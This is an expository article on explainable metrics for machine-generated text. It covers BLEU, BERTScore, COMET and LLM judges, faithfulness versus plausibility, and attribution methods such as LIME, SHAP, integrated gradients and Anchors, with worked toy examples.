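# Explainable evaluation of generated text: why metrics should justify their scores, and the tools that do

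## Text-generation metrics and what counts as an explanation of a score

Explainable evaluation of generated text is a branch of natural language processing that studies metrics that give reasons for their scores. In this field, a metric is any automatic procedure that grades machine-written text. Developers of translation systems, summarisers and chatbots rely on metrics because human readers are slow and expensive. Most metrics return a single number, from which a developer can tell that one version of a system is probably better than another, but not what is wrong with the text or whether the score has a sensible basis.

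*Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) defines natural language generation (NLG) as building software that produces coherent and readable text. The input may be a document, a data table, a user's question or an image. Grading the output is hard mainly because most NLG tasks have many good answers. For example, two summaries of one article can share few words and both be fine. Human judgment therefore remains the gold standard. In translation, people usually judge adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps) and fluency (whether the translation is good language, regardless of the source).

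The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition for translation metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and given a score of 25%. The competition's human raters used a scale on which 0% meant "broken" and 33% meant "flawed", so 25% falls between the two. A translation with the right meaning but dreadful grammar could also score 25%.

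### Four kinds of metric

The oldest metrics count shared words. They need a reference, a version that a person wrote, and they ignore the source. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the output's one-word to four-word runs that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Take "We don't speak Italian." as the reference and count punctuation marks as words. Two of the five words in "I don't speak Spanish!" match, so p₁ is 2/5. One of its four two-word runs matches, so p₂ is 1/4. No longer run matches, and BLEU comes out at zero. But the flawless "We do not speak Italian." also gets zero, since it too shares no four-word run with the reference. Software for scoring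 single sentences smooths such zeros away, and BLEU properly belongs to whole test sets, over which it pools the counts.

ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, works on the same principle, counting units such as n-grams, word sequences and word pairs (*ROUGE*, 2004). Its common single-word version measures the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. "We don't speak Spanish." and "I don't speak Italian." both score 4/5 on this measure, although one names the wrong language and the other has the wrong speaker.

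Word counting also fails on paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper's metric, also called BERTScore, compares meanings instead of spellings. A pretrained language model turns each word of the output and the reference into an embedding, a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore pairs each reference word with the output word whose vector is most similar and averages those similarities to get recall, R. Pairing in the other direction gives precision, P, and the final score is F = 2PR / (P + R). In the Italian example, "Spanish" would presumably pair with "Italian" with fairly high similarity, since the two words occur in much the same contexts, so the worst error in the sentence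 might lower the score only slightly.

Such a score is also hard to interpret without knowing what range the metric uses in practice. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a research team that lost trust in BERTScore because it gave 0.74 to a nonsensical output. But 0.74 means little by itself, because BERTScore uses only a narrow part of its nominal range. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by averaging the score over a million randomly paired sentences to get a baseline b, then reporting (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.70, a score of 0.74 would become about 0.13. Scores can also be hard to compare across languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found a scoring bias between languages, so 25% for an English sentence may not indicate the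 same quality as 25% for a Czech one.

A third approach trains a model to predict human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, feed in the source, the translation and the reference. A multilingual language model encodes each one separately, and COMET averages the word vectors into one vector per sentence: s, h and r. It then builds the combined vector

[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

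in which ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so that the later parts register how far the translation departs from the source and the reference. A small neural network maps this to one number, and training adjusts the whole until its numbers lie close to the human ratings. After the averaging, nothing in the output points back to a word. "Spanish" has dissolved into several hundred coordinates. A sibling metric, CometKiwi, works from the source and the translation alone, which makes it usable on live output for which nobody has written a reference.

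The newest kind of metric is the judge, a large language model instructed to grade the text. Its output is text, so it can contain whatever the prompt requests, from a score alone to a score with an explanation. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) builds a low-cost judge on OpenAI's gpt-5.4 with a prompt that requires a score but no list of errors or justification. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) uses open models of under 30 billion parameters, which respond to a single prompt with a score, marked errors, suggested corrections and a full rewrite.

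### Testing a metric against people

Researchers decide whether a metric is any good by meta-evaluation, which usually means measuring its agreement with human ratings. A simple version takes pairs of translations of the same source, one of which people rated higher, and counts how often the metric puts them in the same order. Rei and colleagues use a form of Kendall's tau:

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

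If a metric gives both translations in a pair the same score, the pair counts as discordant. For English to German, the COMET paper reports correlations of 0.248 for BLEU, 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.427 for its best COMET model, which means they ordered about 62%, 68% and 71% of pairs correctly. The data excluded pairs whose human scores were within 25 points of each other, so even the best of the three misordered more than a quarter of fairly clear cases.

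Segment-level agreement is how closely a metric matches human judgments of single sentences or passages. System-level agreement is how closely it matches the human ranking of translation systems when its scores are averaged over everything each system produced. The two can differ widely, as these WMT25 results from Lavie and colleagues show. The results are averages over the 14 language pairs with references, and higher is better.

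| Metric | Kind | Compares the translation with | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | word overlap | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF | overlap of character runs | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | trained on ratings | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
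| GPT-4.1 | judge | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |

GPT-4.1 ranked first at system level but eighteenth at segment level. This difference matters because an explanation justifies one score for one text, and a judge that ranks systems well may still score that text wrongly. chrF and BERTScore performed better than the organisers expected. The organisers suspect that harder sources, longer passages and a wider range of languages contributed, but they had not confirmed this.

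### What a reason can look like

Several additions could accompany the 25%. The simplest is a highlight, which would mark "I", "Spanish" and perhaps the exclamation mark in colour. A variant, attribution, gives every word a number for its contribution to the score, and might assign most of the lost points to "Spanish" and almost none to the punctuation. Both show a reader where to look but not what is wrong there, and some errors don't correspond to any word in the translation. If the translation had been "We speak Italian", the error would be a missing negation, and only a highlight on the source word "Non" could show it.

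An error label adds the kind of error and often its severity. "Spanish" is an accuracy error because it changes the meaning, while the exclamation mark is at most a style error. Labels also let a developer count how many translations in a batch of ten thousand changed the meaning. A written reason can connect the error to its evidence. For example, it can explain that the source has "italiano", so the language should be Italian, and that "parliamo" is a first-person plural, so the subject should be "we". Labels leave out this evidence, but free text is harder to count and easier to get wrong.

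The corrected version, "We don't speak Italian.", shows what the generator should have written and leaves the reader to work out the difference. The difference is plain here, but if the corrector had also changed "don't speak" to "have no knowledge of", corrections of real errors would be mixed with stylistic changes. Lavie and colleagues, whose competition rewarded minimal corrections, found that systems struggle to keep their edits small.

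A corrected text can also be used to test the metric. If only "Spanish" is changed to "Italian", the rise in the score shows how much it depended on that word. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) describes as the nearest input for which the model would have given a different output. The paper also lists decision rules, which state sufficient conditions for an output, and the training examples that contributed most to it.

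The competition has shifted towards these richer outputs. In the 2025 illustration, the score came first and the error spans second. WMT (2026) put error-span detection first and score prediction second, and replaced correction with a yes-or-no task of judging whether a passage is free of errors.

Even the most detailed explanation of the score won't reveal why the generator wrote "Spanish." The cause might lie in the generator's training data or in how it picks words.

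### Interpretable metrics and explainable ones

BLEU doesn't come with an explanation, but a reader can redo the arithmetic above by hand and see exactly why the score was zero. Leiter and colleagues call this passive interpretability, meaning that a person can understand the model as it stands. Active explainability means that the metric, or a separate program called an explainer, produces information that makes the metric's decision process or output clearer to a certain audience. COMET is not interpretable, but an explainer can probe it from outside. BERTScore falls in between, because people can't read its embeddings but can read the table of word-to-word similarities it computes for every score.

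Leiter and colleagues (2022) describe a general trade-off in which simple formulas are easy to understand but perform poorly, while good metrics are black boxes. The WMT25 results cast doubt on this as a rule. At segment level, chrF, which only counts the character sequences a text shares with a reference, ranked above COMET-22 and GPT-4.1. However, chrF needs that reference, and the only explanation it offers for a score is a list of the matching sequences.

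Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for the score of one output, such as the 25% for "I don't speak Spanish!". Some explanations cover a group of cases, such as all translations in which a name changed. A global explanation describes how the metric behaves in general. For example, it might be that the metric barely reacts when one nationality replaces another, which would be far more worrying than a single lenient score. One way to get a global explanation is to train a simple, readable model to imitate the metric and then study that model.

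### Faithfulness and plausibility

Under the definition of explainability above, information that clarifies the *output* counts as an explanation even if it reveals nothing about the process behind it. Leiter and colleagues deliberately included such information because much existing work provides it, and some of that work is useful. As a result, an explanation can succeed in two quite different ways. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people or matches the explanation a person would have given.

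Leiter and colleagues construct an example in which a metric gives a score of 0.8 to a German translation of "Things became complicated". The translation, "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", uses a verb that means "received" instead of "wurden". One explanation for the score is that the verb is wrong but the meaning is still easy to infer. Another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters, hence 0.8. A translator would accept the first and reject the second as absurd, but the second would be the faithful one if the metric relied on word lengths. A reader couldn't tell which explanation is faithful from the wording alone.

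An explanation of a metric's score can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. SENTINEL-SRC, which the WMT25 organisers ran as a probe, predicts the quality of a translation from the source text alone. Suppose it returned 25% for a translation of "Non parliamo italiano", and a language model explained that the translation has "Spanish" where the source has "Italian". This explanation is plausible, and it correctly describes an error in the translation, but it is unfaithful because the metric would have returned the same 25% for a perfect translation. A faithful explanation would be that source sentences with these features tended to go with low ratings in the training data. That explanation is implausible because no translator would accept it as a reason to mark down this particular sentence.

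Plausibility and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. To test plausibility, researchers compare a machine's explanation with human ones, for instance its highlighted words with those a translator marked as errors. The researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, whose definitions the field has largely adopted, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, since people can only report what they find convincing. They also regard complete faithfulness as a "unicorn", so the practical aim is some degree of faithfulness.

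How to measure the degree of faithfulness depends on what the tester knows about the model. In a linear regression, the true contribution of each feature is its value times its weight, so the tester can check an attribution directly. Occasionally testers can infer the true contributions. The 2022 paper by Leiter and colleagues describes a network that chose between singular and plural verbs with over 99% accuracy. The group studying it concluded that it must rely on the subject of the sentence, so a faithful method should give the subject the highest attribution. Neither approach works for most metrics, so testers usually delete or replace words, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and record how much the output changes. The choice between deleting and replacing can decide the result. Deleting "Spanish" leaves "I don't speak!", which is a bad translation for a new reason.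 The score may stay low even if "Spanish" caused the original penalty, so replacing it with "Italian" is a fairer test.

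## What a developer gains from reasons behind a score

Celikyilmaz and colleagues end their survey with directions for future research, including a paragraph on "Making evaluation explainable". They claim that explanations could help developers find the root causes of a system's quality problems, such as unintentional bias, repetition and factual inconsistency, and that people will trust a text generator more if its evaluation comes with reasons. They report no experiments for either claim, and the methods they cite explain the predictions of classifiers.

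Finding the cause of a fault helps a developer even if nobody's trust changes, and trust can rise while the cause remains unknown. Celikyilmaz and colleagues write about users trusting the generator, but Leiter and colleagues, citing them two years later, write about trust in the evaluation. The later claim is easier to defend, because a convincing explanation of a terrible score should make people trust the metric more and the generator less.

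Leiter and colleagues set four goals for explaining translation metrics:

- **Diagnosing the metric.** Where a metric and human raters disagree, an explanation may show what misled the metric. For example, it may favour wording close to the reference over other correct translations.
- **Making scores accessible.** Someone who reads the target language poorly can do little with a sentence score, but can act on a marked word.
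- **Speeding up annotation.** Annotators can correct a machine's error markings instead of starting from unmarked text.
- **Checking for social bias.** An explanation might reveal that a metric gives men's names more weight than women's in otherwise identical sentences.

A metric could meet all four goals without anyone knowing why the translator made a particular error, so the 2020 claim about root causes is more ambitious than those goals.

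### Equal averages, different repairs

Suppose a developer tests two summarisers on the same 200 news articles. A metric starts each summary at 100 points and deducts 25 for a factual error or 10 for a repeated sentence. The counts are invented, and each summary has at most one fault to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Summariser A | Summariser B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a factual error | 32 | 4 |
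| Summaries with a repeated sentence | 20 | 90 |
| Summaries with no fault | 148 | 106 |
| Average score | 95 | 95 |

Each system loses 1,000 points over 200 summaries, so their averages are equal. But if the developer eliminated repetition by changing the decoding (how a generator picks its next word), B's average would rise to 99.5 and A's only to 96. For A, the developer should start with the factual errors, perhaps by checking the articles and the training data.

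Similarly, *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) cites the E2E challenge, a competition in writing restaurant descriptions from structured data, as a case where systems with similar human ratings behaved very differently.

Software can now draft such a table. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which a judge writes a critique and a score for every output. The tool condenses the critiques of imperfect outputs into a short list of recurring issues and links each critique to the issues it matches, so a developer can see how common an issue is and open the examples behind it. On a set of technical questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the tool flagged 48.1% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers and 23.4% of Phi-4's. Missing links or references affected 9.2% of Mixtral's answers and didn't appear on Phi-4's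 list.

That last contrast needs some caution because the tool builds a separate list for each system. An issue can be missing from one list because it is rare or because it appears there under another name. The 12 practitioners who tried the tool rated its usefulness higher than its trustworthiness (4.33 against 3.83).

Mixtral's most common issue on school mathematics problems was faulty calculation, which appeared in 13.2% of its answers. Yehudai and colleagues suggest adding training examples in numerical reasoning or giving the model a calculator. The training examples would help only if the model lacked practice, and we can't tell from the error count whether it did. A calculator could prevent many of the errors whatever their cause, so a developer can sometimes fix a fault knowing only its type.

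### Why this score, and why this fault

Explaining why a metric gave a score means explaining how the metric behaves. This is different from explaining why the generator made a fault, which is a question about the generator, its training data, its input or its decoding. The two are easy to confuse because both explanations often involve the same words in the text.

van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a player who scored three goals in a match for which the data record only one. A generator that describes the data perfectly will still get the match wrong. They call this a data problem, as opposed to a system problem, in which some part of the generator malfunctions. Suppose a metric with access to the true result marks the summary down because "one goal" should be "three goals". That explains the score correctly, and it would be word for word the same if the data had been right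 and the generator had miscopied them. In the first case the developer has to correct the database, and in the second the generator.

van Miltenburg and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably determine from the output alone how an error came about. For this reason they advise against "hallucination" and "omission" as error labels, since both words describe a process inside the system that the annotator hasn't observed.

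Getting from a low score to a cause takes several steps, and each can go wrong. The developer first has to notice a fault, and a low score is an imperfect sign of one. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), a judge scored 81 of 1,500 outputs below 0.8. When the researchers read those 81, they found that a substantial fraction differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail, so those low scores could be explained, but not by a fault in the output.

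Annotators next locate the fault in the text, so they have to agree on whether to mark words, phrases or whole sentences. Then they name its type, which can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a report credits Player A with 2 points, when A scored 1 and Player B scored 2. An annotator could call this a wrong number or a wrong name. Some annotation schemes settle such cases by ranking the error types, with names before numbers. This makes the counts consistent, but a developer who sees many "name errors" may look for a fault in how the system handles names when the problem is with numbers.

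A language model can also name the errors. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a model analyses each wrong answer and labels the error. A further stage groups the labels into categories and subcategories, and assigns every error to one of them.

To find the cause, the developer needs evidence from outside the output. van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend reading the inputs alongside the outputs, which would expose the missing goals in the match data. Patterns across many inputs can also suggest where to look. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes a table for a system that generates software workflows. Each row lists a test sample's features, marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model's score. Features that often appear with low scores may be causing them, or may just be common in samples that are hard for another reason. A developer can check by changing one feature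 alone and running the generator again, or by building a new test set around that feature.

### Objections and replies

Developers often just want to know which of two versions to release, and a ranking is enough for that. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) find that the studies they survey support using automatic metrics to rank translation systems, but they argue that no single number can characterise how good a model is. In one set of human ratings they discuss, the language quality of summaries had almost no correlation with how well the summaries covered their sources, so an average of the two would not show which was lacking.

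A ranking also depends on how heavily each fault is penalised. If a newspaper deducted 50 points for a factual error instead of 25, summariser A would fall to 91 and summariser B to 94.5, so they would no longer tie. A developer needs the fault counts to redo this calculation for each new customer, because the two averages aren't enough. The objection therefore holds best for routine choices between similar systems with similar faults.

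An explanation can be completely faithful to a score and still be almost useless to a developer. Anyone can check a BLEU score by hand, but learning that few four-word runs matched the reference doesn't help a developer repair anything, because BLEU is only loosely connected with quality. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey of BLEU studies that found the metric useful for diagnosis while developing translation systems, but unsuitable for other tasks or for single segments. Transparency alone is therefore not enough, but this doesn't weaken the case for reasons that refer to faults in the text, such as a wrong name or a missing negation.

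A more serious worry is that explanations may raise trust in a metric that doesn't deserve it. Leiter and colleagues expect researchers to accept a metric more readily if its explanations match human reasoning, and to grow suspicious if they don't. This trust depends on how plausible the explanations are, so persuasive explanations would lead researchers to trust an inaccurate metric more, particularly if the explanations had little to do with its scores.

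The nonsensical output with a BERTScore of 0.74 supports a different lesson from the one Leiter and colleagues draw. Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues (2021) distrusted the score in *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables*, for which they built a dataset for describing tables of experimental results. Leiter and colleagues think they misunderstood BERTScore's narrow range, and that explanations would help to prevent such mistakes. The range was indeed narrow, as the generators Moosavi and colleagues tested all averaged between 0.78 and 0.84. On the same dataset, *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) reports an average of 0.83 for each of four ways of formatting the input table, which could mean that the format made no difference or that BERTScore couldn't detect one.

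But Moosavi and colleagues had a stronger reason to distrust the metric than the score of 0.74. They compared two descriptions of a table showing that an added technique had improved both systems. The accurate description scored 0.86, while one saying the technique had made both systems significantly worse scored 0.87. Rescaling the scores to a wider range can't fix this, because it keeps them in the same order. When people checked the output of the better generators, they found at most about 40% of the statements correct.

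An explanation that only put 0.74 in context would have restored confidence in a metric that was failing at this task. A table of word similarities might have lowered that confidence, if it showed that BERTScore rated "decrease" as a near match for "improves". Developers need their trust in a metric to match its accuracy on their task, so a good explanation will sometimes reduce that trust.

### What researchers use now

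In 2022 Leiter and colleagues suggested four reasons why researchers kept using BLEU when better metrics existed: reviewers didn't demand anything else, BLEU made it easy to compare with old results, new metrics took a lot of computing power, and people didn't trust black boxes. If distrust were decisive, black-box metrics should have spread slowly until someone explained them.

Black-box metrics have spread anyway. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with common text-generation tasks. Among translation papers, the share reporting BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when the share reporting COMET, which is as much a black box as it was in 2020, reached 39.0%. BLEU is still the most common metric in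 translation. Yang and colleagues attribute the persistence of word-overlap metrics partly to datasets that supply a single reference, since overlap with it is quick to compute.

The use of judges has grown faster still, from fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation declined from 51% to 43% over the six years, although papers with a judge were somewhat more likely than others to include it. Part of the attraction may be that a judge can write out its reasons, but judges are also cheap and adapt to almost any task, and the figures don't show how much each of these matters.

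Researchers rarely state what their metrics measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators read 50 papers containing 183 mentions of metrics, and both found a stated quality, such as fluency or factual accuracy, for only 21% of the mentions. They found none for BERTScore. A developer who doesn't know what a score measures can hardly work out why it is low. Published error analyses have also been rare. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found one in only 5 of the 71 papers that presented a system at three text generation conferences, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020.

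Judges could make such analyses much cheaper, but most researchers don't check them against human ratings first. Yang and colleagues found judges in 679 papers, of which 254 made that comparison. In the comparisons that people extracted by hand, judges agreed moderately well with humans on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were each about 0.4 or lower. Written reasons usually concern specific qualities like these, so a judge whose overall scores look sound may still be a poor guide to what needs fixing.

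## How the predictions of text classifiers are explained

Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite three works on explanation, all about text classifiers, programs that label a text as, for example, "positive" or "negative". Two of the works introduce general-purpose explainers, LIME and Anchors, and the third compares both with explanations from people. Several of these methods need only a program that turns a text into a number or a label, so they also work on metrics.

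A classifier can be accurate for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained one to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It labelled 94% of unseen messages correctly, but an explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two topics.

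The methods are easiest to compare on a very short text. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "not bad film" a 0.80 probability of being positive. This table shows its output for every way of deleting words, using invented numbers.

| Other words kept | With "film" | Without "film" |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Film" never makes a difference. "Bad" lowers the probability by 0.40 on its own but raises it by 0.40 after "not".

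### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It makes many variants of the text by deleting random words, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from which words are present. Variants closer to the original text count for more in the fit. The method minimises

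Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is a variant, f the classifier and g the linear model. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the variant and the original grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω limits the explanation to a fixed number of words. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

For "not bad film", eight variants cover every possibility. If each deleted word halves a variant's weight, the best fit is

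g = 0.144 + 0.433 · not + 0.133 · bad + 0 · film

with each word counting as 1 if present and 0 if absent. This gives 0.71 for the full text, although the classifier returned 0.80. No linear model can fit all eight outputs, because the effect of "bad" changes direction when "not" is there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be so non-linear, even close to one text, that no faithful linear explanation exists. They suggest measuring how well g fits the variants and showing the user the result.

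A longer text has too many variants to try them all, so LIME tries only a sample, and two runs may produce different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, at least in emphasis, and argues that users should not overlook the several sources of uncertainty in fitting the local model.

### Shapley values and SHAP

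Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the words are the players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, noting how much the output changes as each arrives, and averaging over every possible order. For word i in a text with n words, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. With three words, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other words, and 1/6 when it contains one. So

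φ(not) = 1/3 (0.40 − 0.50) + 1/6 (0.80 − 0.10) + 1/6 (0.40 − 0.50) + 1/3 (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

φ(bad) = 1/3 (0.10 − 0.50) + 1/6 (0.80 − 0.40) + 1/6 (0.10 − 0.50) + 1/3 (0.80 − 0.40) = 0

φ(film) = 0

The values add up to 0.30, the difference between the classifier's output for the full text (0.80) and for the empty one (0.50). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They add two more properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent word gets zero. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's attribution does not fall. They prove that, among explanations that give each word a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or consistency,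 as the 0.71 above illustrates.

Their method, SHAP, estimates Shapley values. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with weights derived from the theorem. For a three-word text, each variant that keeps one or two words gets a weight of 1/3. The full text and the empty text get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both.

The uniqueness proof doesn't settle which number a developer should use. "Bad" and "film" both get a Shapley value of zero, although "film" is irrelevant and "bad" is half of the phrase that makes the text positive. The value for "bad" is zero because its effects of −0.40 and +0.40 cancel out. LIME gave "bad" 0.13, and deleting it from the full text lowers the output by 0.40. All three figures for "bad" are correct for what they measure, but a reader who sees only a coloured word can't tell which one the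 colour represents.

Exact SHAP values are also hard to compute, because they require the classifier's output for every subset of words, or about a million subsets for a 20-word sentence. The problem is NP-hard, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, so practical versions approximate the values. Most classifiers can't accept a text with a gap in it, so SHAP averages over words that might fill the gap. The usual shortcut wrongly assumes that words occur independently of each other, so the average can include combinations that nobody would write.

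### Integrated gradients

If the classifier is a neural network and its internals are available, an explainer can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A gradient taken only at the input being explained can miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone determines the output.

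Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For text, integrated gradients can use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

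The toy classifier fits the formula F = 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.8nb, where n and b are 1 when "not" and "bad" are present and 0 when they are absent. Suppose n and b could also take values between 0 and 1. When both are 1, the gradients are 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", the same as the drops from deleting each word. Integrating the gradients along the straight line from n = b = 0 to n = b = 1 gives 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which here equal the Shapley values.

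Integrated gradients and the Shapley approach don't always agree. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, because it is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley approach gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their class to satisfy a set of natural axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms, so a developer still has to decide which axioms matter.

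### Anchors: rules instead of weights

A list of word weights doesn't tell the reader where it stops applying. Someone who learns that "not" counted in favour of "not bad film" might expect it to help "not good film" as well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced the weights with if-then rules. A set of words A from the text x is an anchor if

E[ 1(f(z) = f(x)) | z contains A ] ≥ τ

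A set of words A is an anchor if the classifier's label stays the same at least a share τ of the time when those words are held fixed and the rest vary at random. The paper that introduced anchors used τ = 0.95. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" together with "bad".

In the toy example, suppose the classifier labels a text positive when the probability exceeds 0.5. If "not" is kept and the other words can be present or absent, half of the variants are positive, so "not" alone is not an anchor. If "not" and "bad" are both kept, all variants are positive. This rule applies to a quarter of the eight variants, which is its coverage. On real text, the method builds rules one word at a time, keeps the ten most promising, and draws extra samples when two candidates are hard to tell apart. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a precision of 0.95.

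In one study, 26 students saw explanations and then predicted what a model would do on new cases, or answered "I don't know". For a model that predicted people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction only 43.1% of the time, but those predictions were always right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction 89.2% of the time and were right in 68.3% of those cases. After a second explanation, the LIME group was slightly more accurate than the anchor group, at 89.9% against 87.4%. The main benefit of a rule such as an anchor seems to be that people know when it doesn't apply.

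Rules that explain predictions become unwieldy near a classifier's decision boundary. One income prediction, made with a probability of only 0.57, needed a rule (an "anchor") with nine conditions drawn from twelve recorded attributes, which made it of little use for explaining predictions about anyone else.

Ribeiro and colleagues also applied anchors to a translation system. When the English sentence contains "This", "is" and "question", the Portuguese translation almost always contains "Esta", the feminine form of "this", which is correct because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine. This anchor describes how the translation system behaves, whereas the same method run on a metric would describe only the metric.

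### Rationales, selected or written

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the explanation into the model instead of adding one afterwards. A selector network reads the whole text and marks some of the words. A predictor network then sees the marked words alone and predicts the rating. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖prediction − true rating‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

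where zₜ is 1 if the selector marks word t and 0 if it doesn't. The λ₁ term keeps the rationale short. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between marked and unmarked words, so the selector learns to pick phrases. Nobody has to show the model an example of a good rationale.

One model was trained on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. It selected words from each review as the rationale for a rating. For one beer with five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic, 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81% when words were selected using attention weights, which set how much each word counts when a network combines them.

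DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, regard rationales of this type as faithful by construction, since the predictor sees only the rationale. That is true of the predictor, but the selector reads the whole review, and nothing explains why it selects the words it does. Since the two networks learn together, the selector could in principle mark some neutral word whenever a review is favourable, and the predictor could learn to predict a good rating from that word.

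Other models write their explanations. *e-SNLI* (2018) added human explanations to a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on the dataset learned to write their own explanations. In one design, the model predicts a label and then explains it, so the explanation can't have influenced the label. In the other, the model writes the explanation first and bases the label on it. In a manual check of 100 explanations from each of two explain-first models, 49.8% and 64.27% were rated correct, significantly more than for the predict-first design. Explaining first makes the label depend on the explanation, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that explanation.

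### Comparing explanations with people's

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, used the same dataset, in which people had also highlighted the words that justify each label, such as the contradiction between "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and "The kids are frowning". They ran LIME and Anchors on one classifier. They also tried selecting the words with the highest attention weights, with and without extra training terms that push the weights towards a few words, and trained a separate tagger on the highlights. They compared the words each method selected with the human highlights using F1, which combines the share of selected words that people also highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the method selected.

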